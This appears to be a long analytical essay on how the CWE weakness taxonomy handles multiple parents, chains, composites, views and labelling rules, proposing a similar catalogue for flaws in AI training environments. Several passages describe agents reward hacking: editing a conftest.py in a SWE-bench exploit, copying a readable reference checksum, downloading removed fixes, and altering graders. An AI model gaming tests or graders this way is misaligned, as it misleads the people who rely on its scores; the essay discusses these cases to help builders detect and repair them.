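A CWE entry can have more than one parent. CWE-126, Buffer Over-read, covers programs that read past the end of a block of memory. GCVE's *CWE 126* lists its parents as CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read) and CWE-788 (access of a memory location after the end of a buffer). Both are right, because CWE-125 describes the action and CWE-788 describes where it happens. GCVE marks CWE-788 as the primary parent, so analysts who need a single route up the hierarchy have one.

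An entry can also have different parents in different views. GCVE's *CWE 119* lists the general entry for memory buffer errors under CWE-118, on indexable resources, in the Research View. In view 700, which follows the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, the same entry is under CWE-20, on input validation.

Giving an entry extra parents does no harm if labellers choose only the narrowest accurate entry, but some add the parent as well. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows CVE-2022-3491, a heap-based buffer overflow in Vim, with both CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). Every heap-based overflow in CWE is an out-of-bounds write, so the second label adds no information but raises the count for CWE-787 by one.

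This habit affected the 2025 Top 25. A single CNA supplied 1,884 of the 9,468 records that MITRE selected for review, about a fifth. That CNA often chose a correct base or variant and then listed the parent too. The ranking counts every label, so the additional parents considerably affected the data. The Top 25 team removed any label from this CNA if the same record also had one of that label's children, and the number of abstract labels in the list fell significantly.

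The scoring formula shows why such labels matter. MITRE multiplies a frequency score by a severity score and then by 100. The frequency score for an entry X is

Fr(X) = (count(X) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest counts for any entry. Suppose that the highest count is 1,000 and the lowest is close enough to zero to ignore. A parent entry with 200 records and a severity score of 0.6 gets 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12. If a CNA then adds the parent to 300 records that already have the child, and their average severity is similar, the score rises to 30 without a single new vulnerability. Extra labels on the most frequent entry have a different effect. They raise the maximum, which lowers the score of every other entry.

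MITRE describes this correction only for the one CNA, so records from other organisations with the same pair of labels could still count twice. A catalogue of environment flaws could apply the rule to all reviewers' records, and do so when calculating totals instead of deleting what reviewers wrote. The calculation should discard grandparents as well as parents, and follow every parent when an entry has several. Discarding broad labels would be safe only if each record describes one flaw. If a record covers two, the broad label may refer to a second flaw that the reviewer could not identify precisely, and the totals would then omit that flaw.

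### Chains and composites

A chain is a sequence of weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. MITRE calls the earlier weakness primary and the later one resultant. CWE-680, Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow, is a chain common enough to have its own number. A program that stores sizes in 32 bits cannot hold a number above 4,294,967,295. If it needs space for 1,073,741,825 values of four bytes each, the total is 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps around to 4 when stored. The program then reserves four bytes and copies more than four billion bytes into that space.

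MITRE's glossary misprints the number as CWE-691 in its definition of "Chain". CWE-691 is the entry on insufficient control flow management, and the correct number appears under "Named Chain".

Few chains have their own entry number. MITRE's *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5* counted three chains and five composites among 940 entries in 2013. Other chains often appear only as remarks. MITRE's *CWE-285*, the entry for improper authorization, has 21 selected examples of real vulnerabilities, and six of their descriptions begin with the word "Chain". Only three of those six identify the other weakness by number. A reader can work out the other weakness in the remaining three, but a program counting the weaknesses that lead to improper authorization would miss them.

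In a composite, two or more weaknesses must be present at the same time. The standard example is CWE-61, UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following. A symbolic link is a file that redirects whoever opens it to another file. Suppose a program with administrator rights writes temporary data to a file in a shared folder. An attacker who guesses the file's name can put a link with that name in the folder, pointing to the system's password file, and the program will overwrite the passwords. MITRE breaks this down into predictability, insecure permissions and a race condition (a gap in time during which the attacker can act). Eliminating any one of them prevents the attack.

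A weakness can also worsen another that would exist without it. In MITRE's example, errors in handling null bytes (CWE-626) can widen a path traversal flaw by letting an attacker reach files that the program's way of building file names would otherwise block.

Chains and composites are easy to confuse because one repair can stop the attack in either case. They differ in whether that repair can also remove the other flaw. In the chain, correcting the arithmetic makes the reserved memory large enough, so the copy becomes safe too. If the programmer checks the size of the copy instead, the arithmetic is still wrong and may cause trouble elsewhere. In the composite, a random file name stops the attack but leaves the permissions as loose as before, and correcting the permissions leaves the name predictable. A chain therefore has a root cause to label, but no condition in a composite is more of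 a root cause than the others. This test is an inference from the definitions.

A worked example in MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance* shows why a test would be useful. A product numbers its files sequentially and does not check whether the person requesting a file is allowed to see it. MITRE gives the vulnerability two labels, CWE-862 (missing authorization) and CWE-340 (predictable identifiers). It describes them as a combination in its reasoning but as a chain in the final label.

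Neither weakness creates the other, so "chain" does not fit well. An authorization check would solve the problem even if the numbers stayed predictable. Random identifiers would make the files much harder to find, but anyone who obtained an identifier could still open the file. Predictability is therefore more like the null-byte errors, an aggravating condition. A reviewer could reasonably call the pair a composite, because MITRE's definition also covers cases where removing one weakness sharply reduces the risk without eliminating it.

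### Loose composites, peers and overlaps

MITRE uses the informal term "loose composite" for an entry that the public regards as one weakness but that is really a list of separate mistakes. The glossary's example is "insecure temporary file", which could refer to a file with the wrong permissions, a file involved in a race condition, or several other things.

CWE had an entry with that name for twenty years. According to MITRE's *CWE-377*, it entered CWE in July 2006 and was deprecated in version 5.0. The entry named the affected resource rather than the mistake, which led to confusion and incorrect labels. It also combined material from three other classifications, each about a slightly different problem. One covered race conditions, for example, and another working with files in shared directories.

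Some records still carry the old label. CVE-2025-34194 concerns the Windows client of Vasion Print, a printer management product. The client uses the highest system rights to create files in a folder that an ordinary user controls, so the user can plant symbolic links there. CIRCL's *CWE-377* lists the record with both "Improper Link Following" and "Insecure Temporary File". "Improper Link Following" describes what the program does wrong, while "Insecure Temporary File" only identifies the kind of file involved. Retiring an entry also means that related entries need updating. At least one narrower entry on temporary files in MITRE's list still has the deprecated entry as its parent.

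"Reward hacking through the test files" would be a loose composite in a catalogue of environment flaws, because it could cover tests that the agent can edit, tests that it can read and tests that miss a requirement. Each of these needs a different repair. People compiling the catalogue can often recognise such an entry by its name, which mentions a resource (here, the test files) but no specific mistake.

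PeerOf is a weaker link, used for two entries that are similar enough to be worth comparing. In the 4.x releases, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery are peers. An attacker may use both together, but they are different mistakes with different fixes. An analyst therefore can't tell from a peer link whether two labels on a record describe the same mistake.

The Overlaps link added in version 5.0 is more informative. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it is symmetric, like PeerOf. Unlike containment and causation, which have a direction, an overlap gives no reason to prefer either entry.

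The new notes and dimensions on links can supply some of the missing detail, although MITRE expects people to use notes infrequently.

MITRE's page for Improper Authorization already uses dimensions on some of its links to show how the entry differs from related ones. The entry differs from its parent, Improper Access Control, in the type of behaviour, since authorization is one kind of access control. It differs from two of its children, Missing Authorization and Incorrect Authorization, in the property of the behaviour, because "improper" covers both "missing" and "incorrect". The page prints only the parent's value, so a reader has to infer the child's from its name. The links to the other ten children in the same view have no dimensions, and the page has no Overlaps links.

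It is hard to tell how widely MITRE has used the new link, because the report on differences between versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists the fields that changed in each entry but not their new values. For Improper Authorization, for instance, it shows that both the dimensions and the relationships changed, but it does not identify any overlapping pairs. A changed relationship is weak evidence that an entry uses the new link. In many entries, MITRE lists it beside a change in the links to outside classifications, which suggests that the entry only joined a new grouping.

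Users of the older format may not see the new links in full. MITRE released version 4.21 in parallel for tools that cannot yet read the new format, but that version includes some of the new concepts only as notes or in reduced form. A new catalogue could avoid this problem by defining its link types before anyone builds tools for it.

The two explanations of the SWE-bench exploit, a violated trust boundary and poor isolation, are a good candidate for an overlap link. Suppose a builder runs the tests in a fresh container but copies the agent's whole folder into it. The copy includes the nine-line conftest.py, so the exploit still works. Isolation helps only if it keeps the agent's code away from the process that reports the results, which is also what someone repairing the trust boundary would do. The two entries describe nearly the same repair here, although they would differ in other environments.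 The compilers should link them and add a note on which one reviewers should choose when the agent's code can alter the reported result.

### When the evidence does not settle the question

A label sometimes changes as an analyst learns more. In MITRE's file-numbering example, the description mentions only "improper access control", which leads to a pillar. An analyst with only that description should stop there. An advisory also states that the product does not perform authorization checks, which leads the analyst to Improper Authorization and then to its child, Missing Authorization.

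When the candidate entries share a useful parent, a record can use that parent instead of a more specific entry. In another of MITRE's examples, a record about a buffer over-read is labelled CWE-125, the broader entry for out-of-bounds reads. MITRE considers this label imprecise but close enough, and gives the more specific CWE-126 as the best answer.

Recording the flaw under a shared parent entry fails when the candidates are in different branches, because the only entry above both may be too general to be useful. For example, an agent that submits the correct answer without doing the work may have found it in a leaked file or seen it in earlier training. The reviewer should list both candidates, mark them as unresolved and state what evidence would decide between them, such as a log of the files the agent opened. Published totals should count the flaw once, under "unresolved", because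 counting it under both entries would make one uncertain case look like two confirmed ones.

### One label, many labels or separate facets

A catalogue needs a single policy for all these cases. The simplest is to allow one label per flaw. Totals then add up to the number of flaws, and nobody can inflate an entry by adding parents. But this policy discards half of every composite, and it forces reviewers to choose even when two labels fit equally well.

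*A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), by Matt Bishop and David Bailey, was an early criticism of schemes meant to give every flaw a single class. It showed that existing classifications could put the same flaw in different classes, depending on the level of detail and the point of view. One example was xterm, a program that provides a command window. It checked whether the user was allowed to write to a log file and then opened the file. Between those two steps, the user could replace the file with a symbolic link. An analyst looking at the program would see the flaw as the gap between checking and opening, while one looking at the operating system would see it as allowing the same name to refer to a different file.

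To meet their objection, a catalogue would have to fix the point of view and the level of detail in advance, and its questions would have to be precise enough for everyone to give the same answers. Labels would be more reproducible, but labellers would need to know more about each system, and a reader interested in the other point of view would learn nothing from the label. CWE gives up some consistency so that people can apply its entries to a short description.

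Unrestricted labels avoid the forced choice and take little effort. *Terminal Wrench*, for example, allows several exploit labels per attempt. But readers cannot tell how two labels on an entry are related. CWE-122 with CWE-787 is a repetition, CWE-190 with CWE-120 is probably a chain, and CWE-862 with CWE-340 is neither, but all three pairs look the same in a database. Totals also depend on the labellers' habits, as the CNA with 1,884 records shows.

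A third policy is to choose one primary label and connect any others to it with typed links. Reviewers would need only three types: "causes", "also requires" and "possibly instead". Individual records would not need links for containment or overlap, because the compilers would already have recorded these in the catalogue. Analysts could then count either the primary labels or every flaw involved. However, reviewers would have one more thing to disagree about, and MITRE's file-numbering example suggests that they often would.

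The most radical alternative is to drop the single list and describe each flaw by several independent facets. The facets might be the faulty part (grader, files, tools or task description), what is wrong with it (missing, incorrect or exposed), and the effect on scores (too high, too low or random). Two reviewers who disagreed about one facet could still agree on the others, and an analyst could count flaws by any facet. CWE's new dimensions are a step in this direction, although people still use the entries as labels.

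NIST's Bugs Framework goes further, describing every weakness by a cause, an operation and a consequence. The consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, so an analyst describes a vulnerability as a chain from the original bug to the final failure. Irena Bojanova, who leads the framework, set it out in a 2024 NIST publication, *Bugs Framework (BF)*. She objects that many CWE descriptions are imprecise, that entries overlap and leave gaps, and that the causal links between weaknesses are unclear.

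One example is Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. The library did not check a length sent by another computer, so when that length was too large, it read past the end of the stored data and sent back whatever was in memory there. A single CWE label can record only one step of this sequence, such as the over-read, whereas the framework records every step and identifies the missing check as the bug to fix.

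This precision takes a lot of work because an analyst usually needs the source code to fill in each step, and many CVE descriptions do not even state the cause. The framework's published classes mostly concern input checking, memory and data types, so they cover much less ground than CWE. For environment flaws, only reviewers with access to the code could use the framework.

Facets also produce too many combinations. Five facets with four values each allow 1,024, about three for every hackable environment in *Terminal Wrench*. Most would be empty, and many would make no sense. People also need short names for common mistakes, and "answer readable by the agent" is easier to remember and search for than a row of codes.

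A primary label with typed links seems the best compromise for a new catalogue. It keeps the named entries that builders can look up and records the relationships that a flat list of labels loses. The catalogue could add one or two facets, such as the effect on scores, as ordinary fields. No source has tested this arrangement on environment flaws, so its advantage over a single label is a judgement about trade-offs.

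### A readable answer that counts as proof

Suppose an agent's task is to run a long physical simulation and report a 64-character checksum of the result. The grader compares the reported checksum with a stored copy and accepts a match as proof that the simulation ran. The stored copy is in a folder the agent can read, so the agent copies it and gets full credit.

Two entries fit: "reference answer readable by the agent" and "grader accepts a result without evidence of the work". In the exploit, the agent reads the file and then submits the answer. This order does not show that one flaw caused the other, so it is not enough to call them a chain.

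The repairs show more clearly that this flaw is a composite, because either one is enough and leaves the other condition unchanged. If the builder moves the stored checksum out of the agent's reach, the grader still accepts a bare checksum, but the agent cannot guess 64 characters and has to run the simulation to get them. If the builder instead leaves the file where it is and has the grader rerun the agent's code from a new starting point, the copied checksum is useless.

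This example would be a chain if the grader copied its answers to a shared folder at the start of each attempt but failed to delete them before the agent began. Fixing the deletion would also remove the readable file, so the failed deletion would be the primary flaw and the readable answer would be the result.

The labels also depend on the intended task. If the designer cared only about getting the right checksum, accepting it without further evidence would be normal, and the readable file would be the only flaw. Thaman's log-search task seems to be like this, because making the index inaccessible was enough to get honest work from the same agent.

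A composite has no root cause, so choosing its primary label requires a fixed convention. One option is to put flaws in what the agent can access before flaws in what the grader checks. The primary label would then be the readable answer, with an "also requires" link to the grader's flaw. The link is useful to the builder because fixing the grader is the more durable repair. Hiding one file leaves other copies of the answer within reach, and in *Avalon-M1* the agent downloaded official fixes from the internet after the team had removed them from the environment. Having the grader rerun the code with new inputs would block those routes as well.

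### A vague rubric and a lenient judge

In another environment, a judging model marks research reports using a rubric. One criterion awards up to five points if the report "explains its method well". The judge gives all five to a report that names a statistical method but never describes how it was used.

Of the two obvious labels, "vague marking criterion" and "judging model too lenient", the transcript alone supports only the first. The criterion is clearly vague, but a judge is lenient only in comparison with a standard, and this rubric hardly sets one. A reviewer who has seen only the transcript should choose the vague criterion as the primary label and list the lenient judge as "possibly instead".

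A builder can find out more by changing one part at a time. This requires a set of reports that experts consider poor, and a second set that they consider good. The judge scores both sets with the original rubric and again with a precise one, which might require the report to state the data, the steps and the reason for each choice. A stricter judge then does the same. The scores of the poor reports indicate which flaw is responsible:

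| What lowers the undeserved scores | Likely explanation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Only the precise rubric | The criterion is the flaw | Vague criterion |
| Only the stricter judge | The judge is the flaw | Lenient judge |
| Either change, and the original judge is accurate on other precise criteria | The vague wording causes the leniency | Vague criterion, which causes the lenient judging |
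| Either change, but the original judge is generous on other precise criteria too | The high scores need both flaws | Vague criterion, which also requires the lenient judge |
| Only both changes together | Each flaw is enough to cause the high scores | Two separate records |

In the last row, the builder has to remove both flaws, whereas removing either one is enough to fix a composite. An unrestricted list of labels would show the same two labels in both cases, so a builder couldn't tell from it whether to make one repair or two.

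The results will be less clear-cut than the table. A judging model may score the same report differently from one run to the next, so the builder should repeat each measurement and decide beforehand how large a fall in score counts as a repair. The builder should also check the scores of the good reports, because if those fall too, the stricter judge may be marking everything down.

### How the labelling rule changes the totals

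Suppose that an audit covers 50 environments. Thirty have the checksum flaw and twenty have the rubric flaw, and in all twenty the high scores need both the vague criterion and the lenient judge. The numbers are invented, but the same evidence gives very different totals under two rules:

| Flaw type | Every label that applies | Primary label only |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer readable by the agent | 30 | 30 |
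| Grader accepts a result without evidence of the work | 30 | 0 |
| Vague marking criterion | 20 | 20 |
| Judging model too lenient | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Three of these entries are grader flaws, and together they make up 70% of the labels under the first rule and 40% under the second. A reader would conclude that the main problem is graders under the first rule but exposed answers under the second.

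Labelling habits can produce a similar shift under a single rule, even when the environments are the same. If only half of the reviewers add a second label, the total is 75 and the grader's share is 60%. If all the reviewers add second labels and also add a parent entry to the 30 cases of accepting a result without evidence, the total is 130 and the share rises to about 77%.

Counting environments instead of labels removes part of the problem. An analyst could report that the agent could read the answer in 30 of the 50 environments (60%) and that the judge was too lenient in 20 (40%). These percentages can add up to more than 100, so they cannot go in a pie chart. But an extra label on one record changes only that label's percentage, while it would change every percentage in a share of all labels. The counts still miss any flaw that a reviewer did not record, so a report should show the primary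 labels and the full counts side by side and state whether reviewers had to look for secondary flaws.

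## Arranging one catalogue for different users

The way a catalogue groups its entries can change the totals even when no label changes, and it affects whether people find the right entry. In CWE's early drafts, all users shared a single tree that several people had maintained in turn. Christey recalls that the maintainers' inconsistent choices frustrated users and led to wrong labels. The CWE team responded by keeping one set of entries and offering several views of it.

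### How a view works

A view selects entries for a particular purpose or audience and may arrange them under headings. The entries keep their numbers and definitions in every view, so a developer and a researcher who find an entry through different views will record the same label. Views have numbers too, but they are not weaknesses, and MITRE forbids using their numbers as labels.

Permanent numbers make renaming easier. View 1000, the Research View, was first called "Natural Hierarchy" and became "Research Concepts" in September 2008. MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy* records a third name, given in October 2026, but a reference to view 1000 still leads to the same view.

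Some views are graphs, which record relationships between entries, such as which entry is the parent of another. Others are slices, which are flat lists. MITRE compiles some slices by hand, such as the *CWE Cross-section*, a selection that represents the variety of weaknesses in CWE. Researchers can use it to find out how broad a tool or theory is. Other slices are defined by a filter. The filter for the *Comprehensive CWE Dictionary* selects every entry in the catalogue, so a new weakness appears there automatically, whereas somebody has to decide whether to add it to the cross-section.

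### Six views compared

CWE 5.0 has 58 views. The six below differ mainly in how much they include and how many steps a user takes to reach an entry. Most of the sizes come from MITRE's March 2024 labelling guidance, so they are approximate.

| View | Intended users | Size | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (1000) | Researchers, vulnerability analysts, makers of products and testing tools | 954 of the 956 weaknesses | Ten pillars, with several levels below |
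| Software Development (699) | Architects, developers, educators, makers of testing tools | About 400 entries | Groupings, with base entries below |
| Software Assurance Trends (1400) | Researchers studying software security on a large scale | Every weakness | 22 groupings, with weaknesses below |
| Simplified Mapping (1003) | Vulnerability databases such as the NVD | About 130 weaknesses | Two levels of weaknesses |
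| Hardware Design (1194) | Hardware designers and architects | About 100 weaknesses | Groupings, with base and class entries below |
| AI/ML Products (1448) | Developers, customers, educators, researchers | 17 weaknesses | Two groupings, with weaknesses below |

The Research View is the most useful for finding gaps. It is meant to include every weakness, although it currently omits two. Researchers can look for classes with few children, and makers of testing tools can look for related weaknesses that their tools might also detect.

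The Software Development view serves people who think in terms of programming topics. MITRE's *Software Development* describes the view's groupings as a way to simplify navigation. The view was once harder to navigate. Christey's *A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008) reports that it had 672 entries and was up to nine levels deep. MITRE has since reduced it to two levels and retired one grouping for adding "unnecessary complexity and depth".

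Christey's comparison also describes a trade-off between familiarity and consistency. The Development view placed SQL injection under input validation, where many developers would look for it. The Research view treated the missing input check as a separate weakness that can lead to SQL injection. Christey rated the Research view as repeatable but not intuitive, and the Development view as the reverse. Repeatable means that equally skilled people should choose the same entry. These ratings were the CWE team's own judgements, and the team checked repeatability only informally.

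The Trends view is good for broad totals but less convenient for finding an entry, since its 22 groupings hold 956 weaknesses, an average of about 43 each. The Simplified Mapping view is much shorter. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes it as intentionally incomplete and limited to common weaknesses to make it easier to use.

The AI view, which MITRE added in April 2026, covers the security of products that use AI, not the quality of training environments. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists four weaknesses as specific to AI and sixteen as general software weaknesses that also appear in AI products. Three weaknesses, including prompt injection, are in both groups, so the view contains 17 distinct weaknesses, not 20. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the groups' definitions, because a weakness unique to AI cannot also be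 common in other software. MITRE expects to update the view often, partly because its AI working group still has difficulty separating attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

### One weakness in three views

MITRE's *CWE-250*, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", covers a product that performs an operation with more rights than the operation needs. A training environment could have the same weakness if it ran the agent's commands with administrator rights, which might let the agent alter the grader.

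In the Research View, CWE-250 has two parents, Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) and Violation of Secure Design Principles (CWE-657). In the Software Development view, it belongs to the grouping "Privilege Issues". In the Trends view, CWE-250 is under violations of secure design principles, but its parent CWE-269 is under access control.

These differences affect the totals. An analyst counting access-control problems in the Research View would include the records labelled CWE-250, because CWE-250 falls under CWE-269, which is a child of the pillar Improper Access Control. In the Trends view, the analyst would count those records under secure design instead. Both counts would be correct, so anyone who publishes a total should name the view they used.

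### Why a grouping is not a label

The entries in a grouping may share only a topic, rather than a kind of mistake. "Privilege Issues", for example, is a grouping, and a programmer would learn from it only that privileges were involved. The class "Improper Privilege Management" describes what went wrong, which is that a product assigns, changes, tracks or checks privileges incorrectly. Even so, MITRE discourages labellers from using this class because it is so broad.

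Classes and groupings are easy to confuse because both are broad, both have narrower entries beneath them, and "class" and "category" mean much the same in everyday English. Their numbers also look alike, and nothing in the number CWE-265 shows that "Privilege Issues" is a grouping rather than a weakness. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, the page for one of the AI groupings, explains that MITRE has discouraged using categories as labels since 2019. MITRE now prohibits the practice and gives "Frequent Misuse" as one reason.

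MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in CWE 5.0 to reduce this confusion. A program that searches the new data files for the element "Category" will no longer find it. MITRE had explained in an earlier description of the data format that categories replaced what CWE used to call groupings. The change is not yet complete, because MITRE's page for the Research View, updated on the day of the release, still has a row for "Categories" in its table of totals.

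An environment catalogue could avoid the problem by giving permanent numbers only to flaw types. Headings such as "Test suites" would have names but no numbers, and the form for recording a flaw would not accept a heading.

Groupings can also mislead people who use them only to browse. Christey points out that someone looking for cross-site scripting in the "Web Problems" category of an early CWE draft would not have found it. The category did contain a weakness called HTTP request smuggling, but that weakness appeared nowhere else, so users could not see how it related to other weaknesses.

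### How a simplified view distorted the Top 25

Until 2025, MITRE converted all labels to the Simplified Mapping view before calculating the Top 25. NVD analysts usually chose from that view's 130 weaknesses, whereas CNAs could use the whole catalogue. The conversion put both sets of labels on the same scale. According to MITRE's account of the method, it followed three rules:

- If the view contained the labelled weakness, the label stayed the same.
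- If not, the label moved up to the nearest ancestor in the view.
- If the view contained no ancestor, MITRE excluded the label.

CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges) is not in the view, but its parent, CWE-269 (Improper Privilege Management), is, so a record labelled CWE-250 counted as CWE-269. CWE-284 (Improper Access Control) is not in the view either, and because it is a pillar, it has no ancestors, so the rules would have excluded its labels.

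For the 2025 list, MITRE used the labels without converting them. CNAs had labelled 67% of the records in that year's data, up from 53% the year before, so conversion would have discarded detail from a growing share of records. The table compares the two methods using the 2025 data. The zeros are inferred from the conversion rules.

| Weakness | Labels as they stood | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
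| CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management | 219 | 633 |
| CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | 88 | 0 |
| CWE-284, Improper Access Control | 508 | 0 |

Before the conversion, CWE-284 has more than twice as many records as CWE-269. After it, CWE-284 disappears and CWE-269 has 633 records, 414 of which come from its children. The count for CWE-269 therefore depends partly on which children the simplified view omits. If the average severity stayed the same, the 414 added records would nearly triple CWE-269's score in the Top 25.

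The conversion also replaced CWE-250, which MITRE allows as a label, with CWE-269, which it discourages. MITRE's *CWE-269* warns that people confuse the entry with "privilege escalation", which is an effect of many different mistakes, and that the entry is "not useful for trend analysis". Some of the 219 records that had CWE-269 from the start may therefore be mislabelled as well.

Comparisons between years are especially risky. CWE-269 was in the Top 25 in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The change of method is a more likely explanation than developers becoming better at managing privileges. According to MITRE, four weaknesses in the 2025 list have no earlier rank for a similar reason, so the published lists don't show whether they had become more common.

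Discouraged entries fell from 10.19% of the labels on the top 25 weaknesses in 2024 to 5.42% in 2025, and some of this improvement was probably real. MITRE also found a reduction when it converted the 2025 data using the old method, so the change of method was not the only cause. It did not publish the converted percentage, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

People who publish counts of environment flaws could avoid most of these problems by storing the original labels and grouping them only when they calculate totals. If they changed the grouping, they could recalculate earlier years, or at least publish one year's totals under both groupings. This works only if reviewers could choose from the full catalogue when they assigned the labels.

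### Four views of an environment catalogue

Starting with users' tasks makes sense. An early CWE planning document by MITRE lists user groups with their priorities and tasks. Buyers of code scanners, for example, wanted to know which problems a scanner could not detect. For training environments, the four views below would cover the main tasks. They are a proposal based on CWE's experience, and nobody appears to have tested them.

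| View | Users and task | Fields each entry needs | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mechanism | Researchers compare and count mistakes | Parent, level, difference from the parent, overlapping entries | Graph |
| By component | Builders check the part they are working on | Affected components, check, repair | Filter |
| By detection method | Reviewers look for flaws using the evidence they have | Detection method, evidence required, time required | Filter |
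| Quick triage | Teams decide what to check first in many environments | Harm, frequency, cost of the check, reason for inclusion | List compiled by hand |

The entry "test suite does not exercise a required behaviour" would appear in at least three of the views. In the view by mechanism, it would be under "grader checks only part of the specification". A builder would find it under "test suite", and a reviewer under "run a solution that is known to be wrong". It would probably also be on the triage list, because the flaw is common and can let incorrect work earn reward. The entry would have the same number and definition in every view.

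The view by mechanism should be the main hierarchy, since researchers need to add up counts from narrow entries into broader totals without counting a flaw twice. Each entry should therefore have one primary parent for counting, even if it links to others. This view takes the most work because someone has to choose the primary parent for every entry.

A builder's view can be less strict and list a flaw under more than one heading. "Reference answer readable by the agent" could appear under files, tools and error messages, because answers can leak through any of them and a builder working on one part may not look at the others. The headings would then overlap, as in CWE's AI view, so the view would suit browsing but not counting totals.

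Reviewers could use the evidence field to select the checks they can perform with the evidence they have. A reviewer with only transcripts would not see checks that require the grader's source code. The excluded entries show which flaws the review could not have found. Auditors should publish a list of these entries with their results, or readers may assume that the audit covered everything.

The triage list should not be chosen by frequency alone, because *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that the most frequent flaws were not the most harmful. Eight to ten entries would probably be enough for a catalogue of twenty to thirty. Teams should use the list only to decide what to check first. A reviewer who finds a flaw should label it from the full catalogue, because labelling from the list could distort the counts in the same way as the Simplified Mapping view.

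### The cost of another view

CWE 5.0 has 396 groupings for 956 weaknesses. CWE-250 alone belongs to ten groupings and one slice, and has two parents in the Research View. MITRE notes that CWE-250 may overlap with two other entries on privileges. If MITRE merged them, it would have to check all of these memberships. According to MITRE's 2026 release notes, a single new view, based on a guide to secure programming in Python, required nine new groupings. In January 2026, MITRE also issued an unscheduled release to correct relationships in the view for the 2025 Top 25. It changed nine entries, including CWE-269, which was not in the 2025 list.

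A smaller catalogue would have the same problem to a lesser degree. Arranging 30 entries by hand in four views takes at least 120 decisions, and each new entry can require as many as four more. If filters produced the component and detection views, the compilers would only have to arrange the 30 entries in the main hierarchy and choose about ten for triage. They would still have to fill in the fields for components and detection methods, but a good entry needs that information anyway.

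A filter is enough when the recorded fields determine which entries belong in a view and users don't need a hierarchy, as with "all grader flaws that a reviewer can detect without source code". A list compiled by hand is better when choosing the entries takes judgement, as it does for triage, or when the contents must not change. MITRE keeps separate views for different years' Top 25 lists, so an analyst can still look up the 2019 list.

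CWE's AI view falls between the two. CWE-250 has a technology tag that marks it as often prevalent in AI products, and a filter could collect every entry with that tag. But the tag does not show whether a weakness is specific to AI or common to all software, so someone would still have to divide the list into those two groups.

Filters depend on complete tags. If a compiler forgets to record a flaw's component, the flaw disappears from the builder's view without warning, much as cross-site scripting was missing from "Web Problems". The compilers can prevent this by making the field compulsory and showing untagged entries under a separate heading.

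Some users need only a shorter page, not another view. CWE's entry pages have presentation filters that show different fields to educators, tool developers and people assigning labels. Version 5.0 added a default "Simple" filter that shows only the key elements. An environment catalogue could show builders the check and the repair first, and leave the links and the history for researchers to open.

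## Writing labelling rules and testing whether people agree

Besides an entry's name and definition, someone assigning a label needs to know whether they may use the entry, what evidence it requires and which similar entries to rule out. MITRE has added such guidance to CWE over many years. The guidance is a useful model for environment flaws, although there is only limited evidence that it makes labels more accurate.

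### Usage labels and mapping notes

Every CWE entry has one of four usage labels under its title. Analysts may use an Allowed entry to classify real vulnerabilities, and an Allowed-with-Review entry after reading its notes carefully. They should not use a Discouraged entry, and they must not use a Prohibited one, such as a grouping or a deprecated entry.

The usage label links to mapping notes that explain it. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry for improper input validation, is a good example because people have overused it for years. It covers products that fail to check, or wrongly check, that input has the properties needed to process it safely. Its notes have five fields:

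| Field | Content for CWE-20 |
|---|---|
| Usage | Discouraged |
| Reasons, from a fixed list | Frequent misuse, frequent misinterpretation, abstraction |
| Rationale | Labellers choose it for reports with little information, even when a narrower entry would fit. They also use it for mistakes in transforming input. |
| Comments | Make sure the mistake was in checking the input, not in changing it to make it safe |
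| Suggestions | Nine other entries to consider |

Seven of the nine suggestions are narrower kinds of CWE-20, such as failing to check a quantity or a data type. The other two, CWE-116 and CWE-790, cover mistakes in transforming input. MITRE explains the difference with a program that puts a person's last name into a database query. "O'Reilly" is a valid name, so it passes the input check, but the apostrophe has a special meaning in the query. Deleting the apostrophe would store the wrong name. The program has to escape the apostrophe, which means marking it as ordinary text, and failing to do so belongs under CWE-116. A labeller can therefore ask whether a perfect input check would have solved the problem, and rule out CWE-20 if it would not.

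MITRE also publishes worked examples that give the reasoning behind each label. One concerns a "stack-based buffer over-read". A search for "stack-based" returns CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow. MITRE rejects that entry because an overflow is a write, and a second search leads to CWE-126, Buffer Over-read. The rejected entry is probably the most useful part of the example, because a labeller in a hurry might have chosen it.

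A shorter checklist, MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips*, has nine steps. Five come before the labeller starts searching, including reading the examples and learning the key terms in the glossary.

### Controlled words

The glossary matters because CWE gives some ordinary words a fixed meaning. The last column below is a proposal for environment flaws:

| Word | Meaning in CWE | Example for environments |
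|---|---|---|
| Missing | The developer has not attempted the behaviour | Missing test for a required behaviour |
| Incorrect | The developer attempted it but got it wrong | Incorrect expected value in a test |
| Improper | Either missing or incorrect | Only for classes and pillars |
| Insufficient | The strength varies on a scale, and the context determines how much is enough | Insufficient number of random inputs |

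Whether a flaw is labelled "missing" or "incorrect" affects the evidence a reviewer needs as well as the repair. A reviewer can prove that a test is incorrect by pointing to one line, but has to search the whole test suite to show that a test is missing.

MITRE discourages "sanitize" and "cleanse" in names and descriptions because people use them for too many different things, which may cause labelling errors. It discourages "insecure" because the word doesn't indicate what the developer did wrong. The word still appears in the name of CWE-922, "Insecure Storage of Sensitive Information", which the glossary gives as an example of a class. CWE-20 was called "Insufficient Input Validation" until January 2009, when MITRE began using "improper" as a general term.

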